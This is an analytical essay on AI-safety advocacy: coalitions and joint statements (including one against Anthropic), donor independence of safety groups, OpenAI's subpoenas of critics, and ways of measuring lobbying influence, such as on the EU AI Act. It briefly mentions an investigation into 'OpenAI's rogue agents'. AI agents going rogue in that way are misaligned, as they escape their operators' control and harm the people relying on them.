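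The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays the logos of 42 organisations, none of them a leading AI developer. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, Progressive Democrats of America, the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) and the protest group PauseAI. More than 100 individuals also endorsed the text, including Bannon, Rice and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader.

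The declaration's backers present it in very different ways. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace the human person and the family. The campaign group Ekō, which runs a public petition for the declaration, focuses on money. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) warns that billionaires such as Musk and Altman are treating the world as a laboratory. Another version of the petition, *Pro Human Declaration*, sets a target of one million names, which the organisers plan to deliver to policymakers and company executives.

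Each group can recruit its own supporters this way without asking a Christian conservative to denounce billionaires or a socialist to defend the traditional family. The disadvantage is that a million signatories would want different things, much as the 50,000 who signed the pause letter did.

The first official response FLI could cite was its partnership with Florida on companion chatbots, which it announced within a week of the declaration. Such a partnership takes time to arrange, so talks had probably begun before the declaration appeared.

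### The Assembly and the Coalition

On 15 September 2026 FLI hosted the Pro-Human Assembly, a one-day meeting in Washington that built on the declaration. FLI counted more than 650 attendees, while the New York Times reported several hundred. Sanders and Bannon spoke. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) reports that the programme also included Senator Marsha Blackburn, Casar, the archbishop of San Francisco, several union leaders and Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic over safety fears.

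An event like this can show journalists and politicians that people with little else in common will share a stage. Afterwards, the participants return to their own organisations, and nobody has the job of turning the 33 principles into laws or products.

The similarly named Pro-Human AI Coalition is supposed to do that kind of work. It has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Tomicah Tillemann is its chief executive and Lara Galinsky is its executive director. Its steering committee consists of FLI, the Quebec AI institute Mila, the Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and Project Liberty, which the businessman Frank McCourt founded. The members include the Atlantic Council and an AI governance programme at Oxford, which are both known more for publishing reports than for holding rallies.

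The Coalition runs five programmes. One coordinates policy work across US states, the federal government and international bodies. Another designs technical foundations for AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair". The other three bring together countries outside the US and China, test campaign messages, and try to create demand for better AI products.

Outsiders can hold the Coalition to account for its work. In two years' time, anyone could ask Tillemann which bills the policy programme had worked on, or whether any company had used the technical designs. Such questions would make no sense for Bannon and Nader, who only signed the declaration. But the Coalition's aims are very broad for a new body, and a member could contribute to one programme while ignoring the other four. FLI has a leading role in the declaration, the Assembly and the Coalition, so the three are not independent evidence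 of a growing movement.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

Most joint statements on AI address the whole industry, but *The MisAnthropic Statement* singles out one company. CAIS and a long list of prominent people issued it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. They declared that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company" and urged readers to reject what they saw as a reckless attempt to amass power. The text contains no request for investors to keep away or for Anthropic to do anything in particular.

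The signatories were even more varied than those of the March declaration. Max Tegmark of FLI, Tristan Harris of CHT and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI ethics. Nobel laureates in physics and economics and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics also signed. About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, and more than 1,000 by 24 November.

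The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) at first announced, in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" a rare coalition. Six days later, it said in its newsletter that it had led the statement. The contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS. The signatories are a coalition only in a loose sense, since they have no shared plan or budget.

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports three charges that CAIS made against Anthropic. CAIS said that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems, yet presents it to investors as an advantage. It also said that the company weakened its safety policy in February by dropping commitments to unilateral pauses, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

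The graders of FLI's AI Safety Index had ranked Anthropic first while making much the same criticism of its pause commitments, and one of them, David Krueger, signed the statement. These positions are consistent because the best of nine companies can still be unsafe. CAIS singled out Anthropic because Anthropic alone markets itself as a safety company.

Anthropic's record on lobbying is mixed. It had endorsed SB 53 and opposed the Illinois liability bill, but in October its draft federal bill leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) judged the draft stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so many state laws.

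The statement's wording is vaguer than the charge CAIS made. The statement accuses Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which a safety advocate can read as lobbying for too little regulation and Verdon can read as lobbying for too much. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, said that the signatories "disagree on almost everything". They could agree about Anthropic partly because nobody asked them what Anthropic should do instead.

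Soares's own reasons, given in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), are more demanding. Anthropic's leaders justify building dangerous technology by saying they can do it more safely than their competitors. Soares replies that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make the race seem necessary. A supporter of faster AI would presumably not have signed a statement that included this demand.

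Anthropic does not seem to have answered the statement in public. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised more than $81 billion, the most in history. Large investors had placed their orders before the statement appeared, so it came too late to affect the sale. It could still have put off buyers on the first day of trading, but the shares closed 17% higher. The date was better suited to getting news coverage than to influencing investors.

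### Safety groups and rights groups

Safety groups and rights groups have also quarrelled over joint statements. FLI's 2023 letter cited a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models. The researchers replied within days that FLI was worrying about imaginary future minds while companies were already exploiting workers and reproducing discrimination. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan called the letter "misleading" and said it ignored the real risks.

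The dispute intensified that autumn, when the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Two days before it opened, more than 100 organisations wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling it a missed opportunity. They objected that the summit focused on remote existential risks and left out the workers and communities that AI affected most. The signatories included Amnesty International, Access Now, the AI Now Institute and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions. FLI attended the summit, as did a few critics, including AI Now.

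The two sets of concerns had to compete for time at a two-day summit, but FLI's declaration, with 33 principles, could include both. It covers human control of AI and companies that exploit children's emotional attachment to chatbots, so neither camp had to give up a subject to sign it.

Some of FLI's critics have since become its partners. The AFL-CIO's technology institute and the Center for AI and Digital Policy both back the March declaration, and the center has also joined the Pro-Human AI Coalition. The center's president, Merve Hickok, has complained that the debate over AI safety crowds out civil rights. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now who now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, endorsed the declaration personally. FLI has in turn joined a campaign against deepfakes, and the two camps also worked together to oppose the federal ban on state AI laws.

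The reconciliation is incomplete. Neither AI Now nor the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) is among the declaration's 42 organisations. Their absence is weak evidence of disagreement, since a group may agree with a text but be afraid to sign it, or may avoid signing texts it did not help to write. But AI Now's objection to the safety camp's priorities has hardly changed. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, criticises Anthropic for focusing from the start on future catastrophes rather than the harm its current products could do, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She and CAIS both think Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved, but CAIS wants the company to take catastrophe more seriously, while Khlaaf thinks it has focused on the wrong risks.

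### Is breadth worth the trouble?

The case for broad alliances assumes that politicians respond when people who usually oppose each other ask for the same thing, that these people can agree on something specific, and that they will still agree once a law is being written.

If unlikely allies such as Bannon and Sanders both want limits on AI, a Republican senator can support those limits with less fear of looking like a Democrat. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Pro-Human Assembly. But Warren and Sanders are old allies, and Sanders had announced his bill and held a Senate briefing on the subject before the Assembly met, so her support is poor evidence that an unlikely alliance changed anyone's mind.

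Bannon's appeal was a better test, because he wanted Trump to act by executive order. Two weeks later Trump hosted the heads of Nvidia, Meta, Google and other technology companies for lunch and condemned any government regulation of the industry, according to World Socialist Web Site's *Trump condemns regulation in meeting with technology oligarchs* (2026). The outlet is fiercely hostile to everyone who attended, but the meeting shows that technology executives also had the president's attention. An alliance between the left of one party and the populist right of the other can also leave out the politicians in between, whose votes usually decide whether a bill passes.

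The declaration's aims are more specific than sceptics might expect, and include a demand for criminal liability. But the allies differ on how to achieve what they want. At the Assembly, Sanders called for a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American computer chips. A government could try both, but Xi would have less reason to sign a treaty with a country that was trying to stop China from obtaining chips.

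Narrower agreements can be more definite. Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, told Curi about a deal between teachers' unions and Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training and gives teachers more information about how the technology works. Only the two sides had to agree, and each had something to offer the other.

Writing a law is harder still, because the drafters must settle questions that a declaration can leave open. A declaration can refer to "certain egregious harm", but a criminal statute would have to specify which harms count, what the executive must have known, and whether the rule also covers a small charity that releases an open model. Each answer gives some coalition partner a reason to leave. Supporters of a federal bill may also be asked to accept a trade. Megan Garcia, whose son died after using Character.AI, said before the Assembly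 that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's online safety. A safety group that had waited years for rules on catastrophic risk might be tempted by a similar bargain.

The broadest AI alliance to succeed in Congress helped defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025. Its members only had to oppose the ban, so they could do so for different reasons. To pass the bill that Sanders and Casar have announced, supporters would need a majority for every clause, including the definition of superintelligence.

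## Funding and independence

A group that signs a statement against an AI company, or campaigns for a law the company opposes, may upset its donors. Independence here means freedom to reach and publish a conclusion that a donor dislikes. Knowing who appoints an organisation's directors is not enough to judge this, because a board that no donor controls may still decide to keep quiet.

An organisation without donors can still lack independence. A volunteer who works for Google may hesitate to criticise the company, even if it has never funded the organisation. Having many donors does not guarantee independence either. Fifty technology companies that each supply 2% of a budget could all dislike the same privacy bill, whereas one person who makes a large donation and has no further involvement has little continuing influence over the recipient.

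### The argument from leverage

People on every side of the dispute over AI rules tell their readers to follow the money. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of posts accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign, and blames industry insiders for spreading much of it. Critics of the AI companies make a similar charge against safety groups that live on wealth from the industry. Their reasoning has four steps:

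1. An organisation depends on a donor.
2. Dependence gives the donor leverage, even if the donor never issues an instruction.
3. Leverage changes what the organisation says or leaves unsaid.
4. The organisation's positions are therefore not independent.

An organisation's dependence on a donor is better measured by how long its savings would last if the donor stopped giving, and whether someone else would step in, than by the donor's share of its income. An organisation with three years of reserves has time to replace even its only donor, whereas one that spends each grant as it arrives may have to dismiss staff within weeks of losing a donor who supplies a fifth of its income.

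Donors can influence grantees without giving instructions, because grantees anticipate how donors will react. A director who is editing a report on Meta, and knows that a grant from Meta comes up for renewal in March, may soften a paragraph without being asked. Some donors would not punish criticism, and Open Philanthropy even paid for essays that might prove it wrong. But a grantee can seldom be sure how a donor will react, and that doubt alone may lead a cautious director to hold back.

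It is harder to show that leverage changes what a group says, because donors may choose groups that already agree with them. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no company ties are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Alexander is defending the companies' sincerity rather than the finances of non-profits, but his reasoning also applies to non-profits. If so many people hold a belief without being paid to, payment is not needed to explain why a funded group holds it.

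Even if every group in a field is honest, donors' choices about whom to fund can make the field as a whole lean towards their opinions, because groups with other opinions never find the money to grow. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Coefficient may instead have thought that protests were a poor use of money. An outsider cannot easily tell which explanation is right, since PauseAI US goes without the grant in either case.

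The conclusion is also too broad, because donors' interests cast doubt on only some of an organisation's positions. A group that depends on money from a Facebook fortune might be timid about Meta but frank about autonomous weapons. A position that pleases a donor may still be correct. Cases where the donor and the organisation disagree reveal the most about the organisation's independence.

### FLI and its largest donor

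According to its audited accounts, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) depends almost completely on one donor. The Lightcone Foundation gave it $45,197,838 in 2025, over 99% of its revenue. All other contributions came to $36,821. FLI ended the year with net assets of $4.3 million, enough for about five weeks at that year's rate of spending.

But Lightcone is a sister organisation that FLI funded in 2022, probably with money from Buterin's gift, and the two share directors. FLI describes these funds as working like an endowment. The people who could cut off FLI's money are largely the people who run it, so the 99% figure is a poor measure of outside pressure.

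The arrangement may not last long. Lightcone had $147.7 million in assets at the end of 2022, which would cover a little over three years of grants to FLI at the 2025 level. FLI will need new donors fairly soon unless Lightcone has earned a good deal since then or FLI can draw on other parts of the gift, and new donors could have the leverage over FLI that Lightcone lacks.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) states on its finance page that it does not accept money from governments, large technology companies or any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, and names Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. FLI accepted millions from Musk personally in its early years. The policy as published covers companies but does not mention their employees or shareholders, who may soon have far more money to donate.

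Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's directors, has donated to FLI and was an early investor in Anthropic. FLI says he has the same role in decisions as the other four directors and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy. FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, has nonetheless signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic unsafe. FLI's index gives Anthropic the best grade of any company, but outside experts assign the grades.

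Buterin's gift came from a huge quantity of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, that its creators had sent him in 2021 without his asking. He gave most of it away, and one gift of 50 trillion coins and some ether went to an Indian Covid relief fund. Fortune (2021) put that gift's value at more than $1 billion, but quoted the head of a cryptocurrency exchange as saying that the real amount was probably much lower, because the market had too few buyers to absorb so many coins. Similar trouble in selling probably helps explain FLI's loss on asset sales that year.

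A one-time gift leaves the donor with little leverage. Buterin handed over the coins all at once, so he had no regular payments to withhold, though he could have hinted at a second gift. FLI says that he attached no conditions and has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

In 2026 Buterin publicly set out his differences with FLI. He said it had moved from a broad plan for reducing existential risks to cultural and political action, according to an article republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. He supported some of FLI's recent moves but had doubts about large-scale political action. He feared that if politicians enforced restrictions meant to prevent biological attacks, those restrictions could eventually lead to a ban on open-source AI. His own approach, which he calls d/acc, favours open defensive technology such as secure hardware and systems that detect pandemics early.

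FLI has gone ahead with its political turn, including the television adverts and the grants to churches and trade unions, despite the doubts of Buterin, whose money probably still pays for most of its work. This is real evidence of independence, but the test was an easy one. Buterin had no further funding to withdraw and was responding to a change FLI had already made, so FLI never had to choose between his money and its plans. A donor who gives every year and objects before the decision would be a better test.

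Freedom from donors also removes a check on FLI's board, because no outside donor can cut the organisation's budget if the board makes a serious mistake. In 2025 FLI paid board members $470,826 through payroll and $333,185 in consulting fees.

### CDT, CHT and the volunteer model

CDT accepts corporate money, which FLI refuses. In 2024, foundations reportedly supplied about 56% of CDT's income and companies, including AI developers, about 24%. According to ProPublica, CDT's tax return shows that contributions made up 96% of its $11.27 million revenue that year, but the shares from foundations and companies cannot be checked against the return because public copies leave out donors' names.

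If the 24% is right, companies gave CDT about $2.7 million. Losing all of it would have turned that year's surplus of $2.5 million into a deficit of about $0.2 million, which CDT could have covered from savings. It survived a larger drop in 2023, when its revenue fell by $3.5 million, or 31%, while its spending rose by 6%. Its cash income probably fell by less, because accounting rules can count a multi-year grant as income in the year the donor promises it.

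At the end of 2018, CDT's net assets would have covered only about four and a half months of costs. By the end of 2024 they would have covered 22 months, though donors may have reserved some of the money for particular projects. A corporate donor that threatened to withdraw its funding in 2018 could therefore have done serious damage even if it supplied a smaller share of the budget.

A group that can survive losing a donor may still avoid criticising it. CDT's January 2026 report criticised how five AI developers, including Google and Meta, pursue revenue, although a group hoping for corporate gifts would have most reason to spare these companies. CDT also opposed the federal ban on state AI laws, although much of the industry wanted the ban. Both cases are evidence of CDT's independence.

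They do not rule out less visible influence. A group can criticise chatbot advertising at length and then recommend only clearer labels, even though its staff privately think the adverts should be illegal, and outsiders would not notice the missing recommendation. Researchers could look for a pattern by comparing the remedies CDT proposes with those of rights groups that take no corporate money, using enough reports to average out differences in taste.

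Companies can also have ties to an organisation through its board. Julie Brill, CDT's treasurer until October 2024, was Microsoft's chief privacy officer. She was one of 14 unpaid directors listed on that year's tax return. The others included Peter Hustinx, formerly the EU's data protection supervisor, and David Vladeck, who once ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. One company executive could not outvote such a board, but she would hear about a critical report early and could argue against it.

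CHT's finances are harder to assess from outside. US law does not require public charities to disclose their donors to the public. Private foundations do have to publish their grants, so a researcher could reconstruct part of CHT's income from those records. CHT has supported lawsuits against OpenAI and Google, and its co-founder Tristan Harris signed the statement against Anthropic. CHT evidently does not expect to depend on donations from those companies, but its conduct towards them does not show how it would treat a foundation that funds it.

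AI for People runs on volunteers, so donors can put almost no pressure on it by withholding money. But volunteers may face pressure from their employers, and someone who hopes for a job at an AI company may be as cautious as any grantee. Relying on volunteers also limits what a group can find out, since few people can spend six months of evenings checking a company's safety claims.

### Money from the companies' own staff

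Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Using Forbes estimates, Transformer calculated that these pledges were worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, which has since risen a great deal. The pledges are not known to be legally binding, and some of the money will go to other causes, such as malaria prevention. But many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety, and several of the founders have links to effective altruism, so safety groups can reasonably expect a share.

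Some of the non-profits likely to receive donations from Anthropic's employees also check the company's work. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that AI developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that those bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has pointed out that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the same kinds of non-profit. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

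Organisations have very different rules about such gifts:

- METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It says that it has usually been stricter than this in practice.
- Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large AI developers.
- The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the research group FAR AI had no published policy on gifts from developers' employees when Transformer asked in early 2026.

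METR's rule is the most useful of these because it applies to individuals as well as companies. It would not cover every benefit, since METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Money can also reach a reviewer through a foundation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked on that investigation with METR's two researchers, and Coefficient Giving had awarded Redwood almost $36.6 million the previous November, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient's money comes mainly from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Greenblatt could therefore be suspected of going easy on OpenAI because it is an AI developer, or of being hard on it because it competes with Anthropic. The arrangement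 mostly shows how hard it is to find experts with no financial link to the industry.

The Next Web warns that relying on AI wealth will make the budget for scrutinising AI companies depend on their share prices. By one estimate, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees together hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Giving away a tenth each year would provide $37 billion annually. A crash would shrink that sum. The Next Web says the case for scrutiny would be growing stronger at the same time, but this is doubtful because a crash would probably also slow the building of new systems. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, says "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and defends philanthropy as a way to pay for safeguards before governments are ready.

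Dan Hendrycks of CAIS has reportedly claimed that some groups feared losing funding if they signed the statement against Anthropic. The claim is plausible, because two of the known signatories from safety groups had less to lose than an organisation waiting for a large gift. Tegmark's organisation refuses company money, and Transformer had listed Nate Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, among the groups unlikely to get much from Anthropic's shareholders.

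The same pattern would appear even if no group had been afraid. Groups that admire Anthropic are more likely to attract its employees' donations and less likely to sign a statement that calls the company reckless. Some may also have agreed with the criticism but disliked the wording. Hendrycks led the statement, so he had an interest in explaining why other safety groups were missing from it, and none of them seems to have publicly confirmed his account under its own name. A group that was afraid would be unlikely to say so in public, so the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence against his account. Private messages from before the launch in which a group explained why it declined would be much better evidence than anyone's recollection.

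### OpenAI's subpoenas

A company can make criticism expensive even for groups it does not fund. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI used Elon Musk's lawsuit over its change from a non-profit structure to subpoena several organisations that had criticised it. In an American civil case, lawyers can issue a subpoena, which is a legal demand for documents or testimony, to someone outside the case without first persuading a judge that it is justified.

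According to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, received two subpoenas from OpenAI in early August, one for the organisation and one for himself. Encode was sponsoring SB 53 at the time. The subpoenaed groups say in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* that OpenAI wanted private communications about the bill and information about contacts and funders, especially Musk.

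Tyler Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, Field (2025) reports that a man came to Johnston's home with legal documents on 19 August. The San Francisco Foundation received a subpoena after it led a petition asking California's attorney general to block OpenAI's restructuring.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called this ordinary evidence-gathering. He said that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. The Decoder quoted one of OpenAI's lawyers, Ann O'Leary, accusing the critics of dodging the question of who paid them. Musk owned a rival AI company, so a campaign he secretly funded would have been relevant to the case.

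This defence explains why OpenAI asked about Musk much better than it explains why OpenAI requested communications about SB 53, a bill that was not at issue in his lawsuit. Johnston's group, The Midas Project, was also not an obvious front for Musk. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports that the group had written that Musk ran his own AI company so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison". None of this proves that OpenAI meant to frighten anyone, since lawyers in a large case often ask for more than they need.

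People can fairly ask who funds an advocacy group, but opponents can use the answer to put pressure on donors. The US Supreme Court recognised a similar danger in 1958, when it ruled that Alabama could not force the civil-rights group NAACP to hand over its list of members. A group that voluntarily names its main donors gives the public most of what it needs to judge a conflict of interest, without revealing who has spoken to the group in confidence.

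The subpoenas burdened small organisations, whatever OpenAI's purpose was. Encode had only three full-time staff. Calvin described the episode as the most stressful period of his professional life in a post reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of news reports about its subpoena. He suggested that making a group uninsurable could restrict its speech as effectively as intimidation.

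The recipients kept speaking out. Encode continued to support SB 53, which became law that September, and Calvin and Johnston both described their experiences publicly. There is more evidence of an effect on other groups. Many of the non-profit leaders TechCrunch contacted for its October 2025 article on the dispute, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, asked to remain anonymous to protect their groups from retaliation.

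Money offers some protection against this kind of pressure. FLI spent $4.4 million on legal and professional services in 2025 and could afford a long dispute over documents, while a one-person group might have to close. Such a group may be able to resist pressure from a company only with a large donor's support, which would give the donor some leverage over the group.

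## How influence is assessed

An organisation that is independent of its donors may still have no influence. To assess influence, a researcher has to distinguish it from output, access and outcomes. Output is what the organisation produces, such as a report, an advert or an open letter. Access is contact with decision-makers, such as a meeting with a minister or an invitation to testify. An outcome is what happens afterwards, such as a new law. Influence is the part of the outcome that would not have happened without the organisation.

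Signatures and press mentions measure an organisation's output, and meetings measure its access. All three can rise even when the organisation has no influence. FLI's pause letter collected tens of thousands of signatures, but none of the leading laboratories paused. These counts can also miss influence, such as when a lobbyist persuades a committee's lawyer to change one definition.

Measuring an organisation's influence means comparing what happened with what would have happened without its work, which nobody can observe. Researchers who study campaign messages can estimate the difference by showing a headline to one random group of readers and not to another. They can't do the same for the lobbying of parliaments, because there aren't many identical parliaments to divide into random groups.

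Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, describes three further difficulties. First, a group can work through several channels, such as private lobbying, public opinion and elections, and a company can influence a government simply because it might invest elsewhere. Second, opponents lobby too, so a group that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse. Third, a group that shapes a bill before its publication has no need to lobby afterwards, so a researcher who studies only the parliamentary debate will miss its influence.

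### Three methods

Process tracing means reconstructing, step by step from documents and interviews, how a decision came about. The researcher looks at what a group wanted, what it did, whom it reached, how officials responded and how closely the result matched its wishes. One of Dür's examples is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of company heads. Cowles argued that the Round Table had helped bring about the Single European Act, the treaty behind the EU's single market. She based this on the group's access to leaders, the reappearance of its ideas in official decisions, and the timing.

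A researcher who knows one case well can compare several explanations for it. But the record usually has gaps, and if the decisive conversation was private, the researcher may wrongly conclude that there was no influence. Interviews don't reliably fill these gaps, because lobbyists tend to claim credit and officials to deny that anyone swayed them.

Researchers also disagree about how much change counts as influence. One study found that an oil industry forum had achieved its aim of preventing the EU from setting up a compensation fund for oil spills. The study still concluded that the forum was not particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür replies that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential.

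Attributed influence is how influential a group is said to be when a researcher asks the group, its rivals or outside experts. Asking is fairly cheap and can cover every channel of influence at once, but it measures reputation. Groups may exaggerate their influence to impress their members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. On European trade policy, non-governmental organisations complained that business had all the influence, while business lobbyists complained about the power of non-governmental organisations. Experts may just repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful.

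Preference attainment measures how close a final decision is to what a group asked for. It works even when all the lobbying was secret, and researchers can apply it to many decisions at once. An American project that followed 98 issues found that a group's money only weakly predicted its success and that business did only slightly better than other groups. In the EU, LSE's *Contrary to popular opinion business actors are less successful than citizen groups* (2015) reports that 65% of citizen groups "won" and 12% "lost" when they tried to influence legislation, and that business did worse.

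Companies with large lobbying budgets, such as Meta, can still count as losers because "winning" here means only that the law moved in the direction a group wanted. If most new EU proposals add rules that citizen groups favour and companies oppose, companies start at a disadvantage, and a company that gets a rule cut in half may still count as a loser.

Dür thinks process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it, so he recommends combining them. One procedure compares a group's view of its own influence with other participants' views and then with the researcher's reconstruction. This takes a lot of time, which leaves fewer cases to generalise from. There is also no rule for what to conclude when the methods disagree.

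### A worked example

Suppose that 0 stands for no regulation of AI and 100 for the strictest rules anyone has proposed. The current law is at 20, a group wants 90, and the legislature settles on 60. The group started 70 points from its aim and finished 30 points from it:

attainment = 1 − 30/70 = 0.57

The group can truthfully tell its donors that it got more than half of what it asked for. But suppose the legislature would have reached 50 anyway, because of a scandal or because other groups wanted the same thing. The group then moved the law by only 10 points:

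the group's own share = 10/70 = 0.14

Both figures describe the same law, but the 60 is on the public record, while the 50 is an estimate of what would have happened without the group. The group's share would double to 0.29 if the true figure were 40 instead of 50, and fall to zero if it were 60.

The group's stated aim is also an uncertain guide to what it wanted, because campaigners often ask for more than they expect to get. If this group would have been content with 70, its attainment was 1 − 10/50, or 0.80. A group that asked for 60 from the start and did nothing further would get the maximum score of 1.

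The same bias affects a method called paired comparison, which gives an actor a point for each rival whose position was further from the final decision than its own. When two researchers applied it to the 1992 climate convention, the United States scored much lower for influence than the EU or Japan. Dür suggests this may be because the method penalises extreme positions, even when an actor has moved the decision a long way towards its own position.

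Defensive campaigns need a different calculation. Suppose the law is at 60, companies want to cut it to 20, and the legislature settles on 45. A before-and-after comparison shows that the group defending the law lost 15 points. But if the law would have fallen to 25 without the group, the group saved 20 points. The successful campaign against federal pre-emption of state AI laws was defensive in this sense, and it left the law unchanged.

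Adding up results across issues causes another problem, because some issues matter much more to a group than others. A group that wins only a fifth of its demands may still be very influential if those are the ones it cares about and it made the rest to bargain away.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its intended use. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. A general-purpose system, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has no single intended use, and the proposal did not cover such systems as a category. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) compared fitting them into the law to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

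The Future of Life Institute (FLI) commented on the Commission's preliminary white paper and published a position paper in August 2021, according to its *EU AI Act* page. The position paper asked the EU to take account of the full and future risks of AI, according to *Literature note on Future of Life*. The position paper cited the language model GPT-3, which often linked Muslims with violence.

That November Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations among national governments, added an article on general-purpose AI. The article left most duties with whoever put such a system to a regulated use. Shrishak and Uuk (2022), who worked for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and FLI respectively, complained in *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* that the article still failed to address the harms.

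FLI wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems by default and to make their creators share responsibility for safety. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022) summarises its reasoning that software spreads to new uses much faster than the EU can pass new laws. In October 2022 ten organisations, including the rights groups EDRi, Access Now and Bits of Freedom, called for duties that would apply before a system reached the market. In their letter, quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022), they pointed out that only a handful of companies, all very well resourced, make such systems.

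The companies wanted roughly the opposite. Google and Microsoft argued that responsibility should fall mainly on firms that use a general system for a high-risk purpose, and OpenAI told officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from firms including Siemens, Renault and Airbus, warned that the European Parliament's version would damage Europe's competitiveness. The following month, Brakel and Uuk (2023) argued in *FLI Position Paper* that computing power, data and talent, not regulation, would decide the future of European AI. That November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general models and proposed codes of conduct instead.

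The law the EU adopted in 2024 does contain binding rules. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the firms that build on them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

FLI did well on preference attainment, since the Commission's proposal had no specific duties for these developers and the final law has a chapter of them. Process tracing gives weaker evidence of influence. FLI raised future risks before Slovenia wrote its article, which is consistent with influence, but a good case would also need evidence from inside the negotiations, such as an official's notes or an early draft that borrowed FLI's wording.

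The obvious rival explanation is ChatGPT, which was released on 30 November 2022, five weeks after the letter from the ten organisations. From then on, legislators did not need a non-profit to explain why general-purpose AI mattered. ChatGPT probably helps to explain why the final rules were so much stricter than Slovenia's, but it cannot explain how the subject entered the negotiations a year before its release. FLI's influence is therefore most plausible in 2021 and 2022, on the decision to deal with these systems at all.

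In Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Mark Surman of Mozilla, like FLI, called for the law to cover general-purpose AI. Surman also warned against being "distracted by hype". If rights groups would have won similar rules without FLI, FLI deserves less credit for them, even though the law gave it much of what it wanted.

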